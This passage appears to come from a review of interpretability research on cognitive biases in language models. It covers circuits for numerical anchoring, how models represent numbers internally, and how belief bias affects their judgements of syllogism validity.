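Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, designed their task to suit patching. They took 100 numerical questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and gave each nine answer options: the true value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. For a question whose answer is 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. The model replies with the letter of an option, so each answer's score is the logit of a single token.

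A sentence about a slot machine that stopped on one of the anchors precedes the question. The matched control replaces the number with a string of X's that takes up as many tokens as the number did.

Like Malberg and colleagues, Owusu and colleagues varied the order of the options to cancel any preference for a letter or position. *Anchored Answers* (2025) traced such a preference inside GPT-2, where "anchored" refers to an option's position, not to a number. The number of options also affected the results. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 2 percent of questions with two options and 66 percent of questions with nine.

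They measured the anchor's effect inside the network as a difference between two logits:

m = logit(letter of the correct option) − logit(letter of the anchor option)

If m is lower after the anchored prompt than after its control, the anchor competes more strongly with the right answer. The table compares the change in m with the change in the expected answer, as a fraction of the distance between the smallest and largest options. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two changes across questions. Each cell lists the low anchor first and the high anchor second.

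| Model | Change in expected answer | Change in m | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.112 / +0.134 | -1.28 / -2.29 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | -0.141 / +0.202 | -3.69 / -7.10 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.035 / +0.042 | -0.12 / -0.31 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | -0.063 / +0.023 | -0.78 / -1.41 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

All four models shifted towards both anchors on average, and m fell every time. But m and the expected answer are not interchangeable. A fall of 7.10 in m multiplies the odds of the anchor option against the correct one by about 1,200, yet the expected answer moved by only a fifth of the range. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with high anchors, the two were only weakly correlated (0.18), and only 65 of the 100 expected answers rose. A circuit that explains m in that case may explain little about the model's estimates.

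### Scoring components and connections

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes impractical for the connections between components because there are so many of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the activations from the control and anchored runs, together with the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes when an activation changes slightly:

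estimated effect on m ≈ (anchored activation − control activation) · gradient of m

A component, or node, gets a high score if the anchor changes its output and m is sensitive to that output. The score of a connection, or edge, combines the change in one component's output with the sensitivity of m to the next component's input. The estimate assumes that m responds linearly, which can fail when the change is large. A refinement called integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient over several points between the control and anchored inputs.

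Scores like these only rank candidates. To test whether the top-ranked ones matter, Owusu and colleagues formed a circuit C from a given percentage of them. They ran the model on the control prompt, kept the activations in the circuit and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. If the circuit carries the anchor's whole effect, m should stay at its control value, even though the rest of the network is processing the anchor. They called the degree to which this happens faithfulness:

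faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

N is the whole network, so m(N) is the control value. ∅ is the empty circuit, so m(∅) is the anchored value. If m is 3 in the control, 1 with the anchor and 2.5 with the circuit protected, faithfulness is (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.75. Owusu and colleagues computed faithfulness from averages over all the questions, so a circuit that recovers too much on some questions and too little on others can still look accurate.

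They repeated the test for circuits ranging in size from 0.1 percent of the network to all of it and took the area under the resulting curve. The table gives the lowest and highest area across the four models and two anchors.

| What the method ranks | Single gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.36 to 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Edges | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

Edges recovered the effect much better than nodes. One reason is that selecting a node includes all its connections, even those unrelated to the anchor, while edges can be selected individually. Random sets of edges scored between 0.25 and 0.33. A circuit that recovers nothing at any tested size up to half the network still scores 0.25, because the curve must rise to 1 between half and the full network.

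These areas are a poor measure of small circuits, because sizes above 20 percent of the network make up four-fifths of the horizontal axis. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with low anchors, the best edge method has an area of 0.92, but the top 5 percent of edges recover only 0.41 of the effect.

### Which edges, and do they work elsewhere?

High-scoring edges started mainly in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models, while in the Llama models they were concentrated earlier and dropped off sharply after the middle. Within any one model, low and high anchors produced almost the same profile across layers, with correlations above 0.99.

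Connections between attention heads make up about 95 percent of all edges but only 68 to 80 percent of the top-ranked 5 percent. Most of the other top-ranked edges run between attention heads and MLPs. In Qwen2.5-7B, edges from an MLP to an attention head are 3.4 percent of the network's edges but almost 20 percent of the circuit's. So MLPs seem to process the anchor's information between attention heads, although the ranking doesn't show what they do to it.

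For each model, Owusu and colleagues compared the top 5 percent of edges for low anchors with the top 5 percent for high anchors and found that 66 to 71 percent were the same. The overlap between a base model and its instruction-tuned version was 64 to 66 percent. They then tested whether a circuit found in one setting recovered the effect in another. The table shows faithfulness at 5 percent of edges.

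| Model and anchor | Own circuit | Circuit found with the other anchor | Circuit found in the other version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
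| Llama-3.1-8B, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Owusu and colleagues conclude that circuits transfer well between low and high anchors but less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B with low anchors, where faithfulness falls from 0.917 to 0.291 when the circuit uses the edges found in the instruction-tuned version. Edge overlap was nearly the same in both comparisons, so it poorly predicts whether a circuit will transfer.

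The contrast between the two kinds of transfer is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With high anchors, two of the four models did at least as well with the other version's circuit as with their own. The instruction-tuned Qwen model transferred poorly between anchors, scoring 0.461 in one direction and 1.743 in the other. The second score means that protecting the circuit pushed m far beyond its control level. The published average for this model is 0.73 because it counts every value above 1 as 1.

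Some results also suggest that the ranking of edges is unstable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered the effect of low anchors twice as well with the circuit for high anchors as with the circuit for low ones. For Qwen2.5-7B with low anchors, the instruction-tuned model's circuit for high anchors recovered 0.777, far more than its circuit for low anchors. If instruction tuning had only rerouted the signal, changing both the model and the anchor should have reduced recovery more than changing the model alone. Larger circuits transferred much better. The area under the curve was at least 0.89 for every transfer between versions, including those that also changed the anchor, so instruction tuning appears to change the ranking of edges more than the route the signal takes.

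### Why the locations disagree

Differences between models seem to explain part of the disagreement about depth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model in which both Huang and colleagues and Owusu and colleagues traced the anchor internally, and both found that its influence was early, despite using different prompts and methods. The anchor acted later in Qwen than in Llama under the same method and prompts, so differences in method or prompts can't explain the gap between the families. The ten heads in the larger Qwen model followed no simple pattern, with three in layers 1 to 3 and the others spread from layer 17 to layer 52 of 64.

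The conflict between ten heads and many edges is probably due mostly to method, since each search can return only the kind of component it ranks. The sizes of the effects are compatible, and both are what we would expect if many components each carry a little of the anchor's influence. Weakening 0.4 percent of the heads in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct removed about 15 percent of the gap between ordinary and anchored negotiations. In the multiple-choice task, the top 1 percent of edges for one anchor recovered between 3 and 37 percent of the other anchor's effect, depending on the model.

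The task could matter too, but nobody has tested it separately. A slot machine's number is plainly irrelevant, but a comparison invites the model to consider the number, and a seller's price is part of the problem. The three groups also used different prompts, so their results don't show whether causal tracing, the search for anchoring heads and the ranking of edges would agree on the same model and task. A useful test would be to weaken the heads that 武並 and colleagues found and check whether the slot machine still affects Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

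### A shifted estimate or a repeated number

In the experiment by Owusu and colleagues, the anchor is also one of the answer options. A high anchor of 49 appears in both the slot-machine sentence and the list of options, whereas in the control prompt 49 appears only once. Attention heads can easily match a token with an earlier copy of itself. The network could therefore favour the option marked 49 because that number appeared earlier in the prompt, without changing its estimate of how many days the answer should be.

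Such copying would lower m. It would also move the expected answer towards the anchor, so the correlation between the two measures can't rule it out. If a tenth of the probability moved from 27 to 49, the expected answer would rise by 2.2 days, or 6 percent of the range from 15 to 49. That is larger than the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B with high anchors. The similarity between the low- and high-anchor circuits doesn't rule out copying either. Owusu and colleagues interpret it as a shared pathway for anchoring, but a mechanism that matches repeated numbers would use the same edges whether the number was 15 or 49.

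The probabilities of the options between the true value and the anchor could distinguish the two explanations. A shifted estimate should make 35 or 40 more probable as well as 49, while pure copying should raise only 49. Owusu and colleagues computed the probability of every option but reported only summaries of the whole distribution. Another test would use an anchor not on the list, such as 52. Copying would then not make any option more probable, whereas a shifted estimate should still move upwards.

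Valencia-Clavijo's results suggest that one model, Llama-2-7B, sometimes copied the anchor. After an anchor of 65, its expected answers to the five questions were all between 61.5 and 65.8, although the questions were about groups of countries of very different sizes. For members of the European Union, its expected answer was 30.9 after an anchor of 30 and 84.2 after an anchor of 85, with the probability tightly concentrated around each. A model that adjusted its own estimate would not land so close to the anchor each time. Llama-2-7B did not always copy, since its expected answers after an anchor of 10 ranged from 18 to 67. Gemma-2B's answers after an anchor of 65 averaged between 51 and 55 and were much more spread out, which is consistent with blending the anchor with other estimates or with copying it only some of the time.

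The negotiation and free-answer experiments avoid a fixed list of options, but they don't settle the question either. A buyer that accepts the opening price has repeated it, but may not have revised its estimate of the product's value. Huang and colleagues' recovery measure would be high for any activation that helped restore the original answer, including one that only copied the anchor.

### What locating the anchor's effect leaves open

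Even a faithful circuit does not explain why a model resists the anchor on one question and follows it on another. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that models were less susceptible when they were more confident, whether or not their answers were correct. This suggests that the anchor's effect depends on how strongly the model favours its own answer when the anchor arrives. A circuit built from averages over 100 questions shows the anchor's route, but not how the anchor competes with the model's own answer on each question.

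The circuit also doesn't show what the network computes. Both hypothetical models of the fjord question have to carry the anchor to the last position, so their circuits could have the same edges and a faithfulness near 1. Telling the models apart requires finding out what quantities those edges carry.

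## Probing how models represent numbers

The edges that Owusu and colleagues traced carry vectors, so an anchor's effect on an estimate depends partly on how those vectors represent numbers. If the network represents every quantity, whether from the prompt or from stored knowledge, as a point along one direction in the residual stream, an attention head that copied part of the anchor's information to the last token position would push the estimate along that direction. The answer would then land between the anchor and the estimate the model would have given without it. If the network instead stores numbers digit by digit, the anchor could change single digits of the estimate, and the answer might land outside that range.

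Most researchers who have probed number representations wanted to explain arithmetic or comparison, not anchoring. Their results are still relevant to the hypothesis because each proposed code predicts a different pattern of shifts.

### What a shared scale would predict

Take a question whose true value is 100, and a model that answers 100 when it sees no anchor. Suppose an anchor gets a weight w of 0.2. If the network blends the two numbers on a linear scale, then

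estimate = (1 − w) × 100 + w × anchor

An anchor of 10 gives 82 and an anchor of 1,000 gives 280, so the high anchor moves the answer ten times as far as the low one. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, the blend is

log(estimate) = (1 − w) × log(100) + w × log(anchor)

The two answers are now 63 and 158. The low anchor divides the estimate by 1.58 and the high anchor multiplies it by 1.58.

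The scale also affects how we read the behavioural results. With these anchors, the A-Index that Huang and colleagues used is 0.20 for the linear blend and 0.10 for the logarithmic one, although the anchor has the same weight in both. Given an absurd anchor of two million fjords, a model that starts from 1,000 and moves 40 percent of the way to the anchor answers about 800,000 on a linear scale but about 21,000 on a logarithmic one. A modest response to an absurd anchor therefore doesn't show that the model discounted it.

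### Evidence for a compressed number line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models short prompts in which a few numbers were set equal to themselves, followed by a new number and an equals sign. They recorded the residual stream at that last sign for numbers clustered around the powers of ten. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most without any information about the numbers, and measured how the spacing along it changes:

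gap between neighbouring clusters i and i + 1 ≈ α × βⁱ

On a linear scale each gap is ten times the one before, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale all gaps are equal and β is 1. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a probe trained to predict the numbers themselves.

| Model | β from PCA | β from PLS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
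| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

PCA gives a scale close to logarithmic or more compressed, though Llama-3.1-8B's value means little because its main direction barely put the numbers in order. The PLS probe gives a less compressed scale in every model and an apparently linear one in Mistral-7B, although that estimate has a standard deviation of 8.28. PLS was trained to predict the raw numbers, so it searched for the direction closest to a linear scale. The same activations can contain both a compressed direction and a nearly linear one.

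*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is better evidence for a logarithmic scale than for a linear one, although later papers, including this one, cite it as evidence for a linear scale. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, because their numbers ranged from two to ten digits. "Linearly" in the title describes the probe, which is a weighted sum of activations. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the logarithms at every layer of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, though fewer than half of them fell within 1 percent of the true number at any layer.

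A network that registered only how many digits it had read would also seem to have a logarithmic number line, because the length of a written number grows roughly with its logarithm. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues' probe did give nearly the same value to numbers of the same length. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested for this effect with random strings of letters as long as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings lined up almost as neatly as the numbers, with nearly the same β (0.53 against 0.54), but their main direction accounted for only about half as much of the variance.

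According to Weber's law, how easily people notice a difference between two quantities depends on their ratio. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in ordinary sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and computed the distance between every pair. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a logarithmic scale predicted these distances better than a linear scale at all 16 upper layers. At the best layers in Llama, the logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance, compared with 14 to 32 percent for the linear scale. To separate a number's size from its length, Cacioli divided the variance between log-magnitude, which accounted for 55 to 63 percent, and the number of digits, which accounted for 8 to 15 percent.

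So length is probably not the whole explanation. But Cacioli's stimuli are poorly suited to showing whether a model encodes which digits a number contains, as opposed to how many. Of the 26 numbers, 16 end in zero, so a separate code for the units digit would have been hard to detect in the distances.

The base version of the Llama model had the same logarithmic structure, so instruction tuning didn't create it. Cacioli suggests that it comes from the training text, where small integers are far more common than large ones, which makes finer resolution more useful for them. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of integers fell with their size roughly as this explanation requires. Testing the explanation would require training models on text with a different distribution of numbers.

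### Digits on circles and numbers as strings

A compressed number line can't explain how models do exact arithmetic, because it makes neighbouring large numbers hard to tell apart. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' wrong answers are often far from the correct value but differ from it in few digits. When the correct sum was 833, Llama 3 8B was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80 percent of its errors were wrong in only one digit.

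They proposed that the network places each digit d on its own circle:

d → (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

They trained a probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested it on the remaining 200. The probes recovered every digit for 91 percent of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other number bases rarely exceeded 20 percent accuracy, and a probe that mapped the whole number to a single circle recovered it less than 1 percent of the time.

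Levy and Geva then gave Llama 3 8B sums such as 375 + 0 and, at layer 3, moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should add five to the digit, modulo 10, and so turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a linear direction gave the exact number less than 1 percent of the time. The model therefore does use the circles, but given the low success rate, it may also represent the same number in other ways.

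This code makes odd predictions about anchoring. If the network copied the tens digit of an anchor of 10 into an estimate of 100, the answer would be 110, so a low anchor would raise the estimate. Blending digits would have a stranger effect still, because 9 and 1 are on either side of 0 on the circle. If the network mixed the leading digit of an anchor of 900 into that of an estimate of 100 with a weight of 0.4, the result would be nearest to 0, so a high anchor would lower the estimate.

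A helix, a circle that advances along a line as it turns, can encode both a number's magnitude and its digits. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that three mid-sized models represent integers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and confirmed by activation patching that the models use it in addition. The findings on magnitude and on digits may therefore describe different parts of one representation. A rough guess about fjords might rely mostly on magnitude, while an exact sum needs the digits.

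Models can also treat a number as a string of characters. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone 21 percent, and the two together 73 percent.

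The models had to pick the test tube whose concentration was closest to a target. For a target of 785, the options might be 685, which shares two digits with it, and 791, which is much closer. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37 percent of the time and GPT-4o 0.02 percent. Probes could recover both the numerical distance and the string distance from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the string distance affected its choices.

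String similarity complicates the example with 100. Anchors of 10 and 1,000 are each one character away from 100, and they are also equally far from it on a logarithmic scale. An anchor of 900 can distinguish the two explanations because it is nine times as large as 100 but only one character away. An anchor of 95 can too, because it is close to 100 in size but shares no characters with it.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

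Models sometimes fail to use information that a probe can easily find. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on the activations picked the larger number 94 to 99 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number.

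The probes could also recover the size of a single number in Mistral-7B, with a median error of 2.3 percent on simple synthetic prompts and 19 percent on scientific papers. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa, but Yuchi and colleagues got accurate readings for both notations by training one probe on both. Similarly, a probe might read the anchor and the estimate equally well partly because of its training.

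Zhu and colleagues also found that a model may not use a number everywhere a probe can read it. Probes could read an input number at every later token, but patching the later tokens that weren't numbers had almost no effect on the model's sum, except at the last token.

Their other interventions on Mistral-7B bear more directly on anchoring. Adding the magnitude direction to the residual stream at layers 14 to 19, while the model was producing its answer, made the answer larger in 73 percent of cases. A shared magnitude code would need to have this kind of effect. But when they patched single digits of an input, each acted separately. In the sum 5678 + 1234, replacing the activation at the 5 with one from a 9 made the model answer 10,912, the correct sum for 9678. The digits may act separately because Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time. An anchor is an input and an estimate is an output,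 so this model might have to convert the anchor from separate digits to an overall magnitude before combining it with the estimate.

In Cacioli's experiment, altering the number line mattered more at an earlier layer than at the layer where it was clearest. Shifting Llama's activations along the magnitude direction at layer 5 changed the probabilities in a comparison task by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the activations matched the logarithmic scale best, the shift had little more effect than a random one. The direction is uncertain, because 26 numbers are too few to determine the probe's 4,096 weights.

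Even if both numbers use a magnitude code, they may not mix. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers in the prompt. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream becomes

x = v₁ f₁(first number) + v₂ f₂(second number)

Here v₁ and v₂ are directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions of each number's size. Because v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, both numbers can still be read separately after the vectors are added. MLP neurons then compare the two numbers. Patching along these directions changed the model's choice, so the model uses them.

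Many anchoring prompts ask whether the true value is above or below the anchor, which may call for a similar comparison. If the network represented its estimate and the anchor along perpendicular directions, copying the anchor would leave the estimate unchanged. The answer would shift only if a later component read a combination of the two. Hindupur and colleagues tested pairs of two-digit numbers that both appeared in the prompt, so the numbers could be represented differently when one comes from stored knowledge.

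A related problem is that the way researchers select neurons affects which kinds they find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and found them in every model. For the best neuron in each, the correlation between predicted and actual responses on new data was between 0.68 and 0.98. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with number produced only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with size. In every model, a criterion that allowed curved responses also identified neurons with bell-shaped responses, which are strongest at a particular size.

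The difference would matter for anchoring. If neurons' activity rises steadily with the size of a number, averaging their activity for 10 and 1,000 would produce a pattern that looks like an intermediate number. Averaging bell-shaped neurons would leave two groups active, one for 10 and one for 1,000, with little activity in the neurons for 100. A later layer might then select one of the two numbers, and the result would look more like copying than a shifted estimate.

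### Numbers in the prompt and the estimate

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the hypothesis in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They first asked whether models represent different quantities in the same way. In some models, a probe trained to predict when a person's career began predicted birth years better than a probe trained on birth years. Birth years and career start dates are naturally correlated, but that correlation alone doesn't explain the result, which suggests that these models barely separate the two.

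They then asked two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models for figures such as a city's population, after showing them example questions and answers about other entities. The models tended to give higher answers when the average of the example answers was higher, even after the researchers adjusted for the true value. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. A magnitude probe's readings at the final question mark also shifted with the examples and were related to the models' answers.

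A shared magnitude code would produce this result. But Takagi and colleagues measured only correlations, so the examples could have affected the probe's reading and the answer by separate routes. The examples are also informative, unlike a slot machine's number.

One result fits poorly with blending of any kind. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded one creative-writing task 100 times in a baseline condition and 100 times with each of four anchors: 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 with the anchors, but the probability of a 4 was nearly the same for all four. If each anchor lowered the average equally, a linear blend would have to give the 3.9 anchor a weight of 0.58 and the 1.0 anchor a weight of only 0.16. A simpler explanation is that any lower anchor made GPT-4.1 less likely to give a 5. The experiment covered a single task,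 chosen because the effect there was strong, and had no matched control with an irrelevant number.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have altered a model's representation of an anchor and measured the effect on anchoring, though the tools to do so exist. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports that editing single internal sites in Qwen3-4B shifted its preference between the numbers 17 and 23 in the predicted direction in 70 of 72 tests, and that matched control edits had much smaller effects.

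Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be convenient to test because it has a single token for every number up to 999, and Huang and colleagues have already measured its anchoring. The prompt would mention an irrelevant 200 and ask a question whose answer the model estimates at about 100. Two edits would each try to change 200 to 700 in only one of the model's number codes. The first would move the anchor's activation along the magnitude direction to the position for 700, leaving the digit circles unchanged. The second would move the hundreds digit from 2 to 7, the opposite point on its circle, leaving the magnitude direction unchanged.

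The benchmark would be to patch in the anchor's whole activation from a prompt that really says 700. The effect of each edit is then

share recovered = (estimate after edit − estimate after 200) / (estimate after whole patch − estimate after 200)

If anchoring depends on magnitude, the first edit should recover most of the effect and the second little of it. If it depends on digits, the reverse should hold. The edits would have to be made in early layers, before attention heads have copied the anchor elsewhere. Random directions of the same strength would serve as controls. Wu and colleagues' work on steering suggests setting the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's size. It also suggests using separate questions to choose the strength and the layer, since both choices can change the apparent result.

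The main obstacle is that edits often fail. Levy and Geva's edits changed the number exactly as intended at most 15 percent of the time, so if an edit doesn't move the estimate, the network may simply still represent the anchor as 200. Asking the edited model to add zero to the anchor would show which number it represents.

The edits wouldn't settle whether the blend is linear or logarithmic, but a behavioural test with widely spaced anchors could. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines a suitable measure:

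log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For a logarithmic blend, this equals the anchor's weight no matter how far apart the anchors are. The anchors in that study differ from the truth by a factor of only 1.5, which is too little to distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one. With a true value of 100 and a weight of 0.2, anchors of 67 and 150 give estimates of 93 and 110 on the linear scale, and 92 and 108 on the logarithmic one. Anchors of 10 and 1,000, with an unanchored control to establish the starting point, would easily distinguish the two scales.

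## Validity and plausibility inside the model: belief bias

Researchers have run the kind of experiment on belief bias that is missing for anchoring. They found where a model's activations reflect whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is believable, then altered the activations for one to see whether the model's judgements of the other changed. This work began with a simpler task, in which a small model only had to finish a syllogism.

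### A circuit that finishes syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave it prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters so that knowledge of the world could not help. The right continuation is C. The obvious wrong one is B, which followed the same words in the first premise, so they measured performance as

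δ = logit(C) − logit(B)

To find the components that use the link between the premises, they changed the second B to an unrelated letter, so that C no longer follows. Patching activations between the two versions showed which components respond to the repetition of B. Early in the network, some attention heads copy from the first premise, which favours B. Others, called induction heads, match the second B with the first and so detect the repetition. A head in layer 11 uses this information at the position of C to write a signal that lowers the logit of B. Later heads carry the result to the last position, and the model's preference moves from B to C.

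Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and point out that human experts instead apply inference rules. The circuit also does not need to represent validity, because it finds the right answer by suppressing a repeated term and the task never requires the model to reject a conclusion.

They checked the circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages. Performance fell when they did this to the circuit's heads and recovered fully when they did it to all the other heads instead. The results were the same when they replaced letters with numbers, or "All A are B" with "Each A is B". They then tested all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms refer to. GPT-2 Medium was at least 60 percent accurate on only four, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. On seven forms, all with a negative premise such as "No A are B", accuracy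 was below 25 percent.

### When the premises are false

Kim and colleagues next replaced the letters with words. Some arguments had true premises, such as that all men are humans and all humans are mortal. Others had a false premise, such as that all people are blond, which implies that all pilots are blond. Disabling the circuit hurt performance on both kinds. Keeping only the circuit restored the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Kim and colleagues concluded that the circuit doesn't depend on content, and that other attention heads carrying world knowledge contaminate it.

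The word "contaminate" doesn't quite fit this result, because on balance the other heads were helping with the arguments that contradict common knowledge. If they only pulled the model towards the believable word, disabling them should have widened the gap between the right answer and the wrong one, but the gap stayed smaller than in the full model.

A second experiment is better evidence that content interferes. The subject of the syllogism, "pilots" in the example, should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people". When Kim and colleagues swapped the subject in arguments made of letters, δ did not change on average (0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.64). In arguments made of words, δ fell by an average of 0.66, about three times its starting value, so the model went from slightly preferring the right answer to preferring the wrong one. The effect varied greatly between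 arguments, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters showed a similar pattern of suppression, but in Qwen2.5 the suppression was at the last position. Llama 3.2 1B was right on every argument made of letters, 81 percent of arguments with true premises and 70 percent of arguments with false premises. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 100, 99 and 90 percent. Pythia-410M did better with false premises (51 percent) than with true ones (40 percent), which is the opposite of belief bias.

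### Four kinds of argument

Belief bias concerns how a syllogism is judged, not how it is completed, so Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether arguments were valid. Their dataset combines the 64 possible pairs of premises with ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, to give 640 syllogisms with plausible content and 640 with implausible content. The table shows one argument of each kind. The last comes from one of their prompts, and the others use the same terms.

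| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All pines are evergreens. All evergreens are trees. So all pines are trees. | All evergreens are trees. All trees are pines. So all evergreens are pines. |
| Invalid | All pines are trees. All evergreens are trees. So all pines are evergreens. | No trees are evergreens. No trees are pines. So all evergreens are pines. |

Ten instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered "valid" or "invalid". In a separate task they saw only a statement, such as "All evergreens are pines", and answered "true" or "false". Each model did both tasks with and without chain of thought.

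Bertolazzi and colleagues measured belief bias as a content effect, which compares accuracy on plausible and implausible conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments:

CE = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

Without chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right on 100 percent of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 60.92 percent of those with implausible ones, a difference of 39.08 points. On invalid arguments, it was right on 98.04 percent of those with implausible conclusions and 67.50 percent of those with plausible ones, a difference of 30.54 points. The average of the two differences is 34.81 points, or 0.348.

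A model that ignored plausibility would score 0, and one that judged by plausibility alone would score 1. A model that called everything invalid would also score 0, because both differences would be zero. This measure therefore avoids the flaw in Poddar and colleagues' measure, which gave models higher or lower scores depending on how readily they accepted arguments.

| Model | Valid, plausible (%) | Valid, implausible (%) | Invalid, plausible (%) | Invalid, implausible (%) | CE | CE with chain of thought |
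|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0 | 32.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 0.361 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 87.3 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7 | 70.1 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 0.218 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
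| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 0.213 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 0.129 | -0.006 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 0.182 | 0.021 |

In nine of the ten models, believability affected judgments of valid arguments more than judgments of invalid ones. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was small and equal for both. Among the students Evans and colleagues tested, believability had more effect on judgments of invalid arguments. The models typically erred by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, while the students typically erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

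### Two directions that partly overlap

To see how the models represent the two judgements, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer. At each layer they took the difference between two averages:

validity vector = average for "valid" − average for "invalid"

plausibility vector = average for "true" − average for "false"

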